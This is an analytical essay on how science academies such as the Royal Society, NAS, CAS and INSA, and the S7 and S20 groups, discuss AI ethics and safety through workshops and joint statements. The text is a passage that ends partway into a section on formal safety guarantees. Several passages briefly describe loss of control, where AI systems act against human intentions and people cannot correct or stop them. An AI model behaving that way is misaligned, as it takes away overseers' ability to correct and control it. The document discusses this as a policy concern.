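# How national science academies discuss AI ethics and safety across borders

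## What science academies are and how official they are

A national science academy is a society of scientists who elect their own new members and speak for science in their country. The Royal Society in London was founded in 1660. The US National Academy of Sciences (NAS), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Indian National Science Academy (INSA) are younger and quite different from it. Since at least 2019, academies have discussed with one another the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in research and medicine, the harm it may do to people, and whether very capable systems will stay under human control. Some of these discussions take place in workshops between two academies, and others go into short texts for the leaders of the G7 (seven large, rich democracies) and the G20 (a wider group of big economies that includes China, India and Russia). Academies from the BRICS countries,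 a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, have their own forum, and international networks link academies almost everywhere.

The people who represent academies at these meetings cannot sign treaties for their countries. They are not simply private citizens, though, because governments founded, chartered or recognised their academies and in some cases fund them. How well an academy's text on AI indicates its country's position depends on how close the academy is to its government.

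### What an academy does

Academies are selective about their members. Nobody can apply to join the NAS. Candidates must be nominated and go through a long vetting before the members vote at their annual meeting in April. The members may elect at most 120 Americans and 30 foreigners a year, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organization and Leadership*. The Indian National Science Academy's *Council* page says that INSA admits at most 60 Fellows a year, and that at least one of the Fellows who back a candidate must vouch for the work from personal knowledge.

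Academies elect members for research they have already done, in any field. The current presidents of the NAS and INSA are a palaeontologist and a structural biologist, respectively. So an academy that wants to comment on AI usually has to assemble a group of people who know the subject, and its president signs a text that others wrote.

The second job is advising government. An Act of Congress that Abraham Lincoln signed on 3 March 1863 legally requires the National Academy of Sciences (NAS) to advise any government department that asks, without pay. Academies also represent their country's science abroad. According to *INSA catalyses & promotes science by identifying, grooming & developing scientific talent*, from India's Department of Science and Technology, INSA's role in the main world body for science dates from a 1968 government mandate, and INSA has formal agreements with more than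 50 other academies. Such ties are much older than the present worry about AI, and they gave academies partners to talk to when the subject came up.

### Four academies and their governments

The Royal Society formally has the most freedom. According to its *Governance* page, the Fellows elect the governing Council from among themselves, and the Council can make the Society's statutes. The Society is also a registered charity, and the Council members are its trustees. In its note on a two-day online meeting about AI with CAS in September 2020, it calls itself a "self-governing Fellowship". It still receives public money, though. The *Royal Society* entry in Fundit, a directory of research funders, mentions a parliamentary grant and describes the Society as a scientific adviser to the British government.

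The NAS is a private, non-profit society, not a government agency, as its website states. The 1863 act gave it its own governance, but a later legal dispute is better evidence of its distance from government. Since 1972 the Federal Advisory Committee Act has required committees that advise the executive branch to meet in public, and has given government officials a part in running them. After the Animal Legal Defense Fund, an animal-protection group, sued the Academy, Congress exempted it from most of the act in 1997. Its committees must still hold most of their information-gathering meetings in public and keep a public file of what outsiders send them. The Academy's operating arm, which President Wilson set up to organise research in preparation for war, is now called the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

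CAS is much bigger, combining a research network, a set of universities and an elected academy. In the 2020 note, it had 104 research institutes, 12 branch academies and three universities, spread over 1,000 sites. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Who We Are* page now lists "more than 100" institutes and, as of July 2026, 888 elected members, and describes the academy as a "national strategic force" in basic research. The elected members form the Academic Divisions. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *History* of these divisions, the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the first list of 233 members in May 1955, and membership is still an honour established by the state. New members now join through what the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *About CASAD* page calls a strict and highly competitive election, so scientists choose scientists, but within a state organisation. One CAS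 institute, the Institute of Automation in Beijing, opened a centre for brain-inspired intelligence in 2015, so CAS can send its own employees who build AI systems to discussions about them.

The Department of Science and Technology administers INSA as one of 26 "autonomous institutes", which are funded largely by government grants. The department says some of these institutes exist so that they can work without day-to-day interference from officials, and INSA's rules give it some of that independence. The voting members of its Council are a president, seven vice-presidents and 22 other elected Fellows. The government may nominate one more Fellow to the Council, but that member cannot vote, and neither can those nominated by other outside bodies. The current government nominee is U. V. Waghmare, the department's secretary. It is unclear how much the lack of a vote limits the government's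 influence, since the government provides most of INSA's funding.

Ranking the four academies from free to unfree, with the Royal Society at one end and CAS at the other, is about right for many purposes. But the ranking hides the fact that all four owe their standing to some act of the state, and that in all four scientists now elect the members. The charters also don't show whether an academy would publish a finding that its government hated, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

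Academies treat their independence as something they still have to defend. The International Science Council and InterAcademy Partnership's *Une déclaration conjointe du Conseil international des sciences (ISC)* (2023) addressed threats to academies' autonomy, and its signatories called freedom from political, commercial and other special interests an essential basis of academies' work. The G7 academies defended institutional autonomy in a June 2025 declaration, announced in the Royal Society's *G7 science academies issue joint statement* (2025). In November 2026 they issued another statement, with the independence of academies in its title, as the Royal Society of Canada's *G7 Science Academies Issue Paris Statement on Academy Independence and Academic Freedom* (2026) reported.

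### Neither diplomats nor private citizens

People who study diplomacy sort international talks into tracks. In track one, governments talk to each other. In track two, private experts talk to each other without government officials. Track 1.5 includes both officials and private experts.

Academy meetings fit this scheme badly. One example is the meeting of the G7 academies in Paris on 18 and 19 May 2026, which the Royal Society of Canada (2026) described. Expert groups from the academies had written three statements, and each academy had reviewed and approved them. Up to this point the process was track two, and no government had negotiated the texts. But on the second afternoon the academies presented the statements to President Emmanuel Macron, and the statements then went to each G7 government through the sherpas, the government officials who prepare the summits.

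It is hard to say how official CAS and INSA are because of the roles their people hold. A CAS researcher at a workshop speaks as a scientist but works for the Chinese state. Waghmare, an INSA Fellow and materials theorist, also runs a government department. A conversation with him could be track two or track 1.5, depending on which job he is doing. This ambiguity lets people try out an idea without committing anyone to it, but the other side may not know whether a government has heard the idea or put it forward.

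### AI ethics and AI safety

Academies raise both ethical and safety concerns about AI. AI ethics concerns how systems treat people and change society: bias, privacy, fairness and the loss of jobs. One example in the 2020 note is photo-cropping software that worked better for white skin. AI safety concerns misuse to cause serious harm, unreliable systems that fail where failure is dangerous, and loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The two areas overlap, since a face recogniser that often fails on darker skin is both unfair and unreliable.

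Academy texts often don't separate ethics from safety. In 2023 the G20 academies asked for guidelines on the "responsible, just, equitable, safe, and sustainable use" of emerging technologies such as generative AI, gene editing and solar geoengineering, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Science academies urge action by G20 nations* (2023). "Safe" is one of five adjectives in that phrase and could mean many things.

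S20 Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the following year's meeting in Rio de Janeiro, is more specific but no better organized. One paragraph moves from fairness and data privacy to energy use and then to well-informed citizens, and ends with the problem of "constraining and aligning" systems that may become more capable than people. A later section on ethical concerns lists privacy violations, disinformation and racial discrimination. It closes by proposing that G20 countries discuss intergovernmental institutions to oversee AI that could operate beyond human control, a large request that a reader skimming for the main point could miss.

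Ethics and safety problems need different remedies. A law against discrimination does little about a system that resists being switched off, and a test for dangerous capabilities will not show whether a bank's software unfairly rejects applicants. A government can also welcome a text that covers both problems but act only on the easier one.

### The groups through which academies speak

The S7, or Science7, consists of the science academies of the G7 countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. They send joint statements to the yearly G7 summit, and 2026 was the 22nd year in a row they had done so, according to the Royal Society of Canada. The subjects change every year. In 2026 they were the Arctic, satellite constellations and brain health.

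The S20, or Science20, does the same for the G20 and so includes the academies of China, India, Russia and Brazil. It began in 2017 as the G20's engagement group for science, a recognised channel for people outside government to send recommendations to the G20. S20 South Africa's *About Science20 (S20)* describes it as a forum with a rotating secretariat, not an organisation, so it has no permanent office to follow up on the previous year's recommendations.

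The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) is a worldwide network of 153 academies of science, engineering and medicine, according to its 2025 highlights for policymakers. It runs conferences, workshops and small grants, and is open to countries outside the G20. In a review of S7 and S20 statements, the IAP (2024) counted 42 themes between 2013 and 2023, so these academies have had many topics besides AI to consider.

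The International Science Council (ISC) has an even broader membership, which includes research councils and international unions for particular sciences as well as academies. INSA represents India in the ISC.

### Notes, summaries and statements

An academy meeting nearly always produces a document, and documents that look alike on a website can have very different backing.

A meeting note is the least official kind of document. The Royal Society and CAS stated in their 2020 note that it was not a verbatim record and did not represent the views or positions of any participant or organisation. Such a note is decent evidence that a subject came up, but poor evidence of who believed what. In the 2020 note, some researchers expect brain-inspired models of empathy to make AI safer, and others caution that talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) may stir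 up fears. Readers cannot tell from the text whether the cautious researchers were British or Chinese.

A chair's summary is sponsored only by the host. The Rio text on AI is a chair's summary, and it opens with a note that its positions are "not necessarily shared by all S20 members", so it cannot be cited as the view of the Chinese or the American academy. The S20 also produced a communiqué that year, and G20 Brasil reported that the academies' presidents had until 19 July 2024 to sign it. Helena Nader, who chaired the S20 that year, listed the communiqué's points on AI in a talk that November. The ninth was intergovernmental oversight of AI that may exceed human control, followed by AI's contribution to the UN's development goals (Nader, 2024). The communiqué is the document to quote for the oversight proposal, rather than the longer, more interesting summary.

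A joint statement carries the most commitment. The leaders of the participating academies sign it and formally present it to the G7 or G20, according to the National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues*. The presidents of seven academies signed the G7 science academies' *Ottawa Declaration* of 2025, in which the academies promised to step up their own efforts to defend the integrity of science. An academy president can commit only the academy. The National Academies describe such statements as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In the S20 statement of November 2026, on technology for disasters, the academies asked for human oversight of systems that use AI and other advanced tools, and left decisions on data governance, safety and security to national authorities, as IT-Online's *G20 urged to look at advanced tech to strengthen disaster resilience*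 (2026) reported.

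## Workshops on AI between academies

Academies compare their views on AI directly in small meetings of a day or two. The Royal Society held one with the NAS on 23 and 24 May 2019 and another with CAS on 28 and 29 September 2020, and published a note on each. From 2022 to 2024, the Austrian Academy of Sciences led an effort that brought in eleven academies and was closer to a research project than a meeting.

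### Who sets the agenda and who stands behind the note

According to the annex to *AI*, the Royal Society's note on the 2019 workshop, a steering group of academy members developed the content. The Society named its own four members: Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist; Robin Grimes, a materials physicist; Gil McVean, a statistical geneticist; and Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist who has also done basic work on machine learning. It thanked the NAS members without naming them. Neither this note nor the later one with CAS records which academy first proposed the meeting.

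The four Fellows contributed as individuals, not as representatives. But Grimes had recently been chief scientific adviser at the British Foreign Office, and McLean became chief scientific adviser to the whole government in 2023. People who hold such posts know how to get an idea to a minister, even when they attend as individuals.

Much less is known about the guests. The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the Society published no list of names. The public record of the dialogue with CAS is a little better. The Royal Society's *International collaboration and AI*, a web page about its meetings, names the chairs as Adrian Smith, a statistician who became the Society's president two months later, and Liu Chenglin, who works on pattern recognition at CAS's Institute of Automation. Footnotes in the Royal Society's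 note on that dialogue suggest who else may have taken part. They cite ultrasound research by Alison Noble and research on carbon emissions by Corinne Le Quéré, both Fellows of the Society, as well as a Chinese atlas of the brain, so each side probably talked about its own work.

Neither note is an agreed position of the academies or the workshop participants. The Royal Society wrote the note on the 2019 workshop. The NAS helped to support and organise that workshop, but according to a footnote it did not write the note and may not share the views in it. The 2020 note has both academies' names in its title and a similar disclaimer. The Royal Society alone holds the copyright and thanks the participants, so its staff presumably wrote this one too. It is unclear how much CAS saw or changed before the note was published in April 2021, more than six months after the event.

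### The 2019 workshop with the NAS

The 2019 workshop aimed to identify where AI and its effects on society needed more research, what policy work should follow, and what countries could usefully do together. The Royal Society reported that machine learning could already detect fraud, monitor jet engines and translate speech, but that attackers could make it fail with specially prepared inputs. Over the next decade, the Society expected robots in homes and on roads, systems that answer questions from the whole web, and personal assistants that could help with lesson plans or health care. It said AI with human-level capabilities would need several conceptual breakthroughs, including in language understanding.

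The Society was somewhat sceptical of the alarming estimates of AI job losses that had dominated the early debate. Newer estimates generally put 10 to 30% of jobs at risk of some automation, with big differences between countries. The actual number depends on factors including labour laws, businesses' incentives to adopt AI, and whether workers can retrain. Electricity took almost 50 years to have a measurable effect on the economy, so AI might change people's lives long before its effects appear in growth figures. The discussion gave too little space to junior staff, who learn their trade on the routine tasks that are easiest to automate. Economists are now studying whether AI is eliminating that kind of entry-level work.

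The outlook for competition was gloomier. Fewer American businesses were opening and closing, and markets seemed to be growing more concentrated. Digital platforms get more useful as more people join them, they often lose money until they are large, and newcomers cannot easily get the data that established firms have. The Society concluded that these forces favour a few very big companies, and it asked how regulators should decide when a company is too big.

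No trade rules for AI existed, so the Royal Society looked at how the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) might apply. Those rules let a state take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security, and other states find it hard to object once it invokes this exception. Because many governments regarded AI as strategic, the Society thought they might use the exception for AI too. Later events supported this prediction. The United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China in October 2022, and China complained to the WTO that December. The American government replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security questions.

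The Society compared privacy law in three places. China has laws on cybersecurity, consumer rights and personal information, backed by criminal penalties and industry standards. The European Union has its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States has no general federal law on data, but it has rules on unfair trade and children's privacy, and some states, such as California, have gone further. As an example of the drawbacks of privacy protection, the note cites a study in which privacy rules reduced American hospitals' adoption of electronic records by 24%. The comparison is useful, but it obscures what is arguably the biggest difference, which is that Chinese law restrains companies far more than it restrains the police. A reader who knew nothing about China could conclude that the three systems differ mainly in how their laws are drafted.

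The most original idea in the note is AI as "civic architecture". It grew out of an argument about democracy, and here the Society did record both sides. One side held that voters need sound information to choose well, so engineers should keep information flowing freely. The other drew on behavioural economics to reply that people are not that rational, and that emotion and culture shape how they vote. The proposed solution is that institutions can be rational when individuals are not, because institutions have rules. AI should therefore work like a public institution, which means it should be open, serve everyone, follow explicit rules, keep a memory that people can learn from, and be subject to some kind of oversight. The examples were standards bodies, British repositories of open data, and formal assessments of how an algorithm affects people. The idea is attractive, but the Society did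 not explain who would own or pay for such systems, which is a serious gap after several pages on how a few companies dominate the market.

The note ends by calling on researchers and policymakers to prioritise (identify pressing needs and work on them), specialise (debate particular uses instead of issuing general statements) and mobilise (support the mechanisms for international cooperation). The advice to specialise is the best of the three, but the Royal Society didn't really follow it, since its call includes no assigned tasks or deadlines. The boxed open questions at the end of each chapter are more useful. For example, a trade official could answer the question of which tariff codes might apply to AI.

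### The 2020 dialogue with CAS

The meeting with CAS, part of a series of policy dialogues between the two academies, covered the state of AI research, AI ethics, and uses of AI in health and climate science. The Royal Society reported a lot of common ground on technical matters, for example that adding many more non-white faces to the training data does not eliminate a face recognition system's errors. The problem is partly theoretical, because a system can perform well on average but badly for one group, and researchers need methods that deal with the worst case.

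If a model's failure could injure someone, its developers should be able to show that it is robust, which roughly means that it keeps working when the data are messy or unexpected. According to the note, some systems can go straight into use so that people find out what works, but for many others, developers should first look for bias, harm and unintended consequences. It is still an open question which systems belong in each group and who decides.

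The note's one paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI) contains its clearest disagreement, between researchers who hoped for machine empathy and researchers wary of any talk of AGI. The hopeful researchers were probably Chinese, since the Royal Society described research on empathy in AI as active in China. The participants did not pursue the disagreement further. But researchers from both countries were already working on the long-term risks of AGI with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. So researchers could discuss the subject openly in 2020, even if some participants thought it a distraction.

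The only direct comparison between the two countries came from the pandemic. In China everyone with a mobile phone had a health code, which they needed to prove that they were healthy, and the government was responsible for protecting the data. Britain had a contact-tracing app with a privacy-preserving design, released in England and Wales four days before the dialogue began. The Society offered the contrast as an example of how culture and circumstances affect trust in AI. But people in China could not enter many buildings without a green code, while nobody in Britain had to install the app. The note does not discuss whether the state may compel people to use such technology, which is a political question. In June 2022 officials in the city of Zhengzhou used the health codes to stop bank customers from protesting about their frozen savings, by turning their codes red.

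Sir Keith Burnett, a physicist who took part, wrote more frankly in a blog post for the Society. He mentioned the heightened political tension between China and the West, and sensed "both possibility and trepidation" among the scientists. He wrote that he had listened carefully as his Chinese colleagues explained the benefits of health tracking to the people of Beijing, and he wondered whether the two sides could learn from each other now that the pandemic had people in the West rethinking privacy. His signed post conveys more of the mood than the anonymous note does, though only from the British side. Neither text covers police surveillance or military AI, and the note mentions face recognition only in relation to its accuracy.

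The participants saw a role for international governance, particularly shared standards. They suggested a research project on how standards had developed in manufacturing and finance. The most concrete proposal was research fellowships, perhaps on questions that combine science with ethics and philosophy, to help early-career scientists from the two countries get to know each other. The fellowships were still only a possibility, to be explored in further online discussions.

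The note's boldest claims are about culture. There were more than 70 sets of AI principles in the world, and harmony was a focus of the Beijing AI Principles but, the Royal Society wrote, not a theme in Western ones. It also wrote that China mostly treats AI as a tool for society, Japan treats it as a partner, and the West may waver between seeing it as a tool and as a competitor. These contrasts are too neat, since the Royal Society had itself suggested harmony, together with compassion, as a possible shared value for AI in its note on the workshop with the Americans. It also acknowledged that some people in China were working towards a society in which humans and AI live in symbiosis, which sounds more like a partnership than the use of a tool.

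### Eleven academies on digital ethics

The Austrian Academy of Sciences set up Academies for Global Innovation and Digital Ethics (AGIDE) to find out whether regions disagree about AI because they hold different values. Ten other academies joined it, those of Australia, Brazil, China (CAS), Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Poland, South Africa and the United States (NAS). The Royal Society did not take part. *Narratives of Digital Ethics* (Wendehorst, Eitenberger et al., 2024) reported the results.

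The team interviewed 75 experts in 28 countries between October 2022 and November 2023. The partner academies helped it find the first interviewees, and it found others through further recommendations. It sorted the answers by theme. The team also held three workshops in 2023 with 29 invited speakers. At the last workshop, small groups discussed six hypothetical futures, on subjects such as social media, AI literacy and climate.

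The programme of the first workshop, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Cultural Dimensions of Digital Ethics* (2023), lists thirteen speakers on 17 and 18 April and allots more time to discussion than to talks. The organisers asked the speakers to describe a good digital future for their region, report what lay people there thought, and name the most annoying cultural stereotype about digital technology.

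Most speakers were uncomfortable representing one culture, since they had lived or worked in several. But Wendehorst and colleagues published many of the speakers' views under their names, with their consent, so the disagreements are much easier to follow than in the Royal Society's notes. Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist, wanted Māori to control their own data and build their own tools, because he thought neither the government nor big technology companies understood what matters to them. Alan Cohn, a former American homeland-security official, said his country likes to get to market first and for a long time saw little value in heavy regulation. Yi Zeng, who runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at CAS, expected AI to become a partner in society with abilities for compassion and morality. His view is close to the hopeful one in the 2020 note, which does not name who held it.

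The main result was that regions differed in what Wendehorst and colleagues call narratives, the stories people repeatedly tell about who is in danger, from whom, and what should happen next. The team had expected regions to put different weight on different values, but the data did not support this. People everywhere cared about justice, dignity and privacy. The team compared the narratives on eight points and found five common types.

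| Narrative | Main character | Position towards technology | Main worry | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloniality | The community | Potential victim | Exploitation by foreign governments and industries | Local technology, or international law |
| Beneficiary | The community and its surroundings | Mostly passive beneficiary | Missing out on prosperity | Culture and education |
| Harmony-Opportunity | The living and non-living world | Active user | Malicious users (Japan); falling behind in prosperity (China) | Culture and education |
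| Silicon Valley | The individual | Active user | Loss of autonomy to malicious users | Technology and markets |
| GDPR | The individual | Potential victim | Loss of autonomy to technology companies | Law |

A country can move from one type to another. Danes used to be fairly relaxed about technology companies, but moved towards the GDPR story after schoolchildren's personal data ended up with Google. In contributions about China, big technology companies were beginning to look like a threat to traditional values, and law like the answer.

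The finding about shared values needs some caution because the interviews were all in English, and the experts were mostly well established and may have come from a small international circle, as Wendehorst and colleagues acknowledge. People who go to the same conferences may well use the same words. The interviews also showed large differences in what those words mean. Freedom can mean a person's right to share their own data, but where community ties count for more, people may view that choice differently because the data also reveal things about relatives and friends. Experts who agree that freedom is a value may therefore partly be agreeing only on the word. The five narratives are based on only a few people for each country, so they are more useful for describing disagreements than for showing what people around the world think.

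Still, the vocabulary would help anyone planning a meeting between academies. Two delegations that both support privacy may disagree about whether the danger comes from the state, from companies or from other users. The comparison of health codes and tracing apps in 2020 raised this question, and the participants could have argued about it openly.

### How the forecasts have aged

The list of expected applications in the Royal Society's 2019 note has proved largely accurate. Systems that answer questions from the whole web, and assistants that help teachers plan lessons, arrived in about four years instead of the expected ten. Robots in ordinary homes are taking longer. The note's list of missing breakthroughs has proved less accurate. AI systems have handled language fluently since about 2022, mainly because companies trained much larger networks on much more text. The Society also named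 data as the main barrier to new competitors, but did not foresee that the cost of chips and electricity would become an equally large one.

The 2020 note is more puzzling, because it already contained some of the evidence. The Royal Society recorded that the computing power behind leading AI systems had grown 300,000-fold within a few years, and that vision models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) tended to be more accurate. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, three months before the dialogue. Yet the research directions in the note are mostly smaller models, small data sets and brain-inspired designs that use less energy, and large language models do not come up. These were reasonable goals, since universities cannot afford to train the biggest models and good data are often scarce. But in describing the research they hoped for,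 the participants seem to have overlooked the work companies were already funding.

The notes anticipated some safety concerns better than one might expect. The 2020 list of open problems includes verification, security and interpretability (working out why a network gives the answers it does), which are all now central to AI safety research. Leading companies also routinely test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. But the notes contain almost nothing about loss of control. The 2019 note includes a warning that stories about AI's long-term dangers could overshadow present problems, and the 2020 note includes a similar warning about AGI. As far as the notes show, nobody at either meeting asked what would happen if the long-term dangers arrived early.

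AGIDE's groups predicted what was coming more accurately than when it would arrive. Wendehorst and colleagues reported that in October 2023 the groups thought it highly likely that people would live alongside human-like digital agents within 15 to 20 years. Three years later, AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves are in everyday use.

### What happened after the meetings

The British and American academies met again on AI at their annual forum on 11 and 12 June 2024. According to the Royal Society, the forum was about science in the age of AI, including new ways of doing research. This topic is narrower than trade law or democracy, and scientists have first-hand experience of it.

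There is no public record that anyone created the fellowships discussed in the dialogue with CAS, or that the two academies held a second dialogue on AI. The Royal Society's list of its AI meetings includes no later one with CAS, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the 2024 forum with the NAS. The two academies did continue their series of policy dialogues. They held the fourth in October 2023, on removing fossil carbon from industrial processes, and the Chinese ambassador spoke at the opening, according to China Daily's *Ambassador speaks highly of cooperation between Chinese and British scientists* (2023).

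The Society continued its contacts with China on AI through other institutions. In November 2023 its chief science policy officer, Rupert Lewis, visited the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where his host expressed hope for more dialogue on AI and data. In January 2026 the Society's president, Paul Nurse, met Wan Gang, who leads the China Association for Science and Technology, a separate body from CAS, in Beijing. Wan called for closer collaboration on AI, according to the association's *Wan Gang Meets President of the Royal Society* (2026).

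By then the two governments were also discussing AI themselves. Officials met in Beijing on 20 May 2025, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired the meeting, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the governments can talk directly, neither needs an academy to carry its messages.

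The NAS and CAS worked together in AGIDE, whose working group included Keith Brown from the NAS, Yi Zeng from CAS, Albrecht Schmidt from the Leopoldina (Germany's national academy), and members from the Chinese and Pakistani academies. But the group was large, and taking part in it was much less intensive than two days of talks between two academies.

In East Asia, engineering academies have held joint events explicitly on AI governance. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean academies added a symposium on it to their 27th round table, in Beijing on 28 November 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Three engineering academies hold 27th East-Asia Round Table Meeting* (2025). AI was a new subject for these long-running meetings. Fourteen members of the Chinese and Singaporean engineering academies met in Shanghai on 28 October 2024 to discuss AI research and governance. The Chinese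 Academy of Engineering's *China-Singapore Symposium on AI Frontiers & Governance held in Shanghai* (2025) describes this as the two academies' first joint academic event since they became formal partners.

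## Joint statements on AI by the G7 academies

The presidents of the G7 science academies, known as the S7, sign the group's joint statements, but not the workshop notes. The academies signed statements on AI in 2019 and 2024, and one on AI and data security in 2025. In 2026 they wrote about other subjects.

### How the academies make a statement

The Royal Society started the S7 in 2005, when Britain hosted the summit, according to Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei (2024). Each year the host country's academy runs the process and first settles the subjects, usually three. *５月２９日幹事会及び記者会見の御報告* (2026), a circular from the Science Council of Japan to its members, explains that the host convenes the meetings that select the themes and compile the texts. Leopoldina (2019) used a softer word, writing that the French academy "proposes" the themes for that year's round. It is unclear how far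 the other six academies can oppose the host's choices.

The academies take months to draft their joint statements. The Royal Society of Canada's *Advancing Science for Society* (2025), the booklet for the Ottawa meeting, describes a year of work by an oversight committee, teams of authors, teams of peer reviewers, and experts from each academy. In 2026 the French academy led, and the others assigned specialists to review each text. The Japanese council assigned the text on satellites to Kumi Nitta of the national space agency, the one on the Arctic to Hiroyuki Enomoto of the National Institute of Polar Research, and the one on brain health to Norio Ozaki of Nagoya University. Canada also had one lead for each subject. If the other academies did the same, only a handful of people per country shaped each text. The AI statements carry only the presidents' names, so outsiders can't tell who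 wrote the most important sentences.

Each academy then reviews the text and decides whether to sign, and academies sometimes refuse. In 2025 all seven signed the statement on AI and data, but the German, American and British academies abstained from the one on migration. The Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025) announced that the Society had signed two statements, without mentioning the third. A signature therefore shows some support for a text, although a president may well sign while disliking some of its sentences.

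The texts are mostly finished by the time the academies meet. In Rome in 2024, the academies presented their statements to President Sergio Mattarella on 11 April, the first day of a two-day meeting, according to the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei. In Ottawa, the panel on AI and data lasted an hour, and two academy leaders described developments in their own countries. The delegates, who included a Canadian official working on G7 policy, presented the statements to the government just before lunch the next day. The academy leaders also set aside an hour to discuss, among other things, how effective the S7 process was.

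President Macron received the 2026 statements at the Élysée Palace, where he talked with the academy leaders and reaffirmed his commitment to open and free science, according to an Élysée account in *Seven National Academies of Science Summit in Paris* (2026), a news item from Japan's science and technology agency, JST. In addition to the delivery through the sherpas, the Science Council of Japan's president, Mamoru Mitsuishi, and a vice-president handed the statements to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 12 June, according to the council's newsletter, *日本学術会議ニュース・メール* (2026). The summit in Évian opened three days later, which left little time to change what leaders would discuss.

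Academies also describe the same statement differently at home. *Brain Health, the Arctic and Satellites* (2026), a release from the German academy Leopoldina, says that the Arctic statement calls on the G7 to uphold the Paris Agreement on climate change and proposes a moratorium on geoengineering in the Arctic. The release from the US National Academy of Sciences, whose government has left the Paris Agreement, mentions neither and refers to cutting emissions "in accordance with national priorities". Both releases may accurately reflect parts of the statement, but a press release is a poor guide to what the seven academies agreed.

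### The 2019 statement

The French academy chose AI, trust in science and citizen science as the topics for 2019. The G7 academies met in Paris in March, five months before the Biarritz summit. Their joint statement *Artificial intelligence and society* (2019) describes AI as "basically a collection of algorithms operating on (usually big) data" and makes eight recommendations.

Most of the recommendations concern fairness and public confidence. The academies wanted societies to share the benefits of AI and watch its effect on jobs. They wanted data to be traceable and free of bias, and personal data to be protected from unauthorized access. They said that anyone affected by an important decision suggested by an AI system should get enough information to challenge it, for example by refusing a treatment. They also recommended research across many disciplines, education for all citizens, and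 exchanges of staff between public research and companies, which they hoped would speed up useful applications.

The academies' reasons for their advice on explanations are still sound. The most successful systems used deep learning, which produced results that were hard to explain, and the academies thought patients and doctors were unlikely to accept a diagnosis without reasons. They asked developers to be open about the trade-off between performance and explanation. They also warned that a system that keeps learning in use can drift, for instance towards treating women or ethnic minorities worse, so somebody has to keep monitoring its output.

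The academies asked the relevant UN body to consider international limits on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They did not call for a ban, and pointed out that one would need precise definitions of "weapons" and "autonomy". If there was no ban, they wanted every such weapon to comply with the laws of war and a specific person to remain legally responsible for it.

In 2019 the academies recommended that AI systems be safe and secure, and said that where people are vulnerable this "may require provably correct systems". For robots they went further and called for software certification and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Engineers had already formally verified small pieces of critical software, such as the controls of driverless trains on the Paris Métro.

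The academies did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI. They ended by complaining that "fantasy narratives" influence the public's view of robots and AI, and that expectations often overestimate the pace of technological change, though the second complaint now looks mistaken.

### The twelve points of 2024

The next AI statement came after the release of ChatGPT, and after the G7 leaders published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. The Lincei hosted the round and also invited academies of social sciences and humanities, so the British Academy signed alongside the usual seven. The round covered six subjects, including nuclear arms control. Mitsuishi chaired the session on AI, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Gサイエンス学術会議2024概要* (2024).

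Several of the twelve points in the G7 science academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) update their 2019 advice. The academies again wanted AI's benefits to be shared (point 9), and now suggested that governments reward systems that serve unmet needs instead of just replacing workers. They also again wanted many disciplines to be involved (point 11) and citizens to understand the technology (point 12).

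Other points concern systems that generate text and images. The academies asked for legally enforced standards for AI-generated content and for ways to trace where content came from (point 3). They thought copyright law needed an overhaul (point 4). Because large systems need expensive computers, the academies proposed research hubs shared between governments, along with data centres that waste less energy (point 5). They also wanted developers to protect powerful systems from cyber and physical attacks, and to tell users how long they keep their data (point 1).

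The remaining five points deal with more dangerous systems, and three of them had no real counterpart in 2019.

The academies saw a difficult trade-off in open models, which anyone can download and change (point 6). Public researchers and small companies benefit, but the public bears the risk of misuse. The academies wanted democratic oversight of decisions to release powerful models openly, and the same safety rules for "all instances of open-source systems" as for closed ones. Applying the same rules to both is fair, but nobody can inspect or recall every copy of a model once it is on thousands of private computers, so any rule has to take effect before release. The academies did not say who should decide whether to release a model, or how powerful it must be to need such a decision.

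The advice on autonomous weapons was arguably weaker than in 2019 (point 7). The academies repeated the worry about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. They noted that some people want a ban and others want strict rules with human oversight, but did not take a side. They replaced the earlier request to the UN with a call for "quick action by society", without saying which institution should act.

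Point 8 is about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. The academies called alignment a requirement because AI systems will gain influence. But they used the word broadly, to cover ethics, cultural diversity and harm to vulnerable groups as well as the technical problem, so a company could claim to have followed this advice by setting up an ethics board. More practically, they suggested that the economic and social costs of alignment should be transparent and should count in decisions about when to use AI systems. Buyers and regulators should know whether a safer system costs more or does less, and by how much.

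The boldest idea is in point 10, which is nominally about cooperation between the public and private sectors. The academies write that society should draw red lines through its regulators and democratic processes, and that developers should "take the onus to demonstrate that their systems do not cross" them. This reverses the usual burden of proof in software, where a company releases a product and others have to show that it does harm. Drug companies, by contrast, have had the burden of proof for decades. The academies did not draw the red lines themselves. This is consistent with their view that the choice belongs to democratic politics, and it also meant the eight academies did not have to agree on where the lines should go.

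### Could anyone supply formal safety guarantees?

The academies made their heaviest demand in point 2. They wrote that as AI systems become more capable and pose a greater threat to human control, "formal safety guarantees will be required" before deployment. They also listed more ordinary requirements: strict testing, monitoring after release (ideally by independent bodies), and documentation of what a system can and cannot do.

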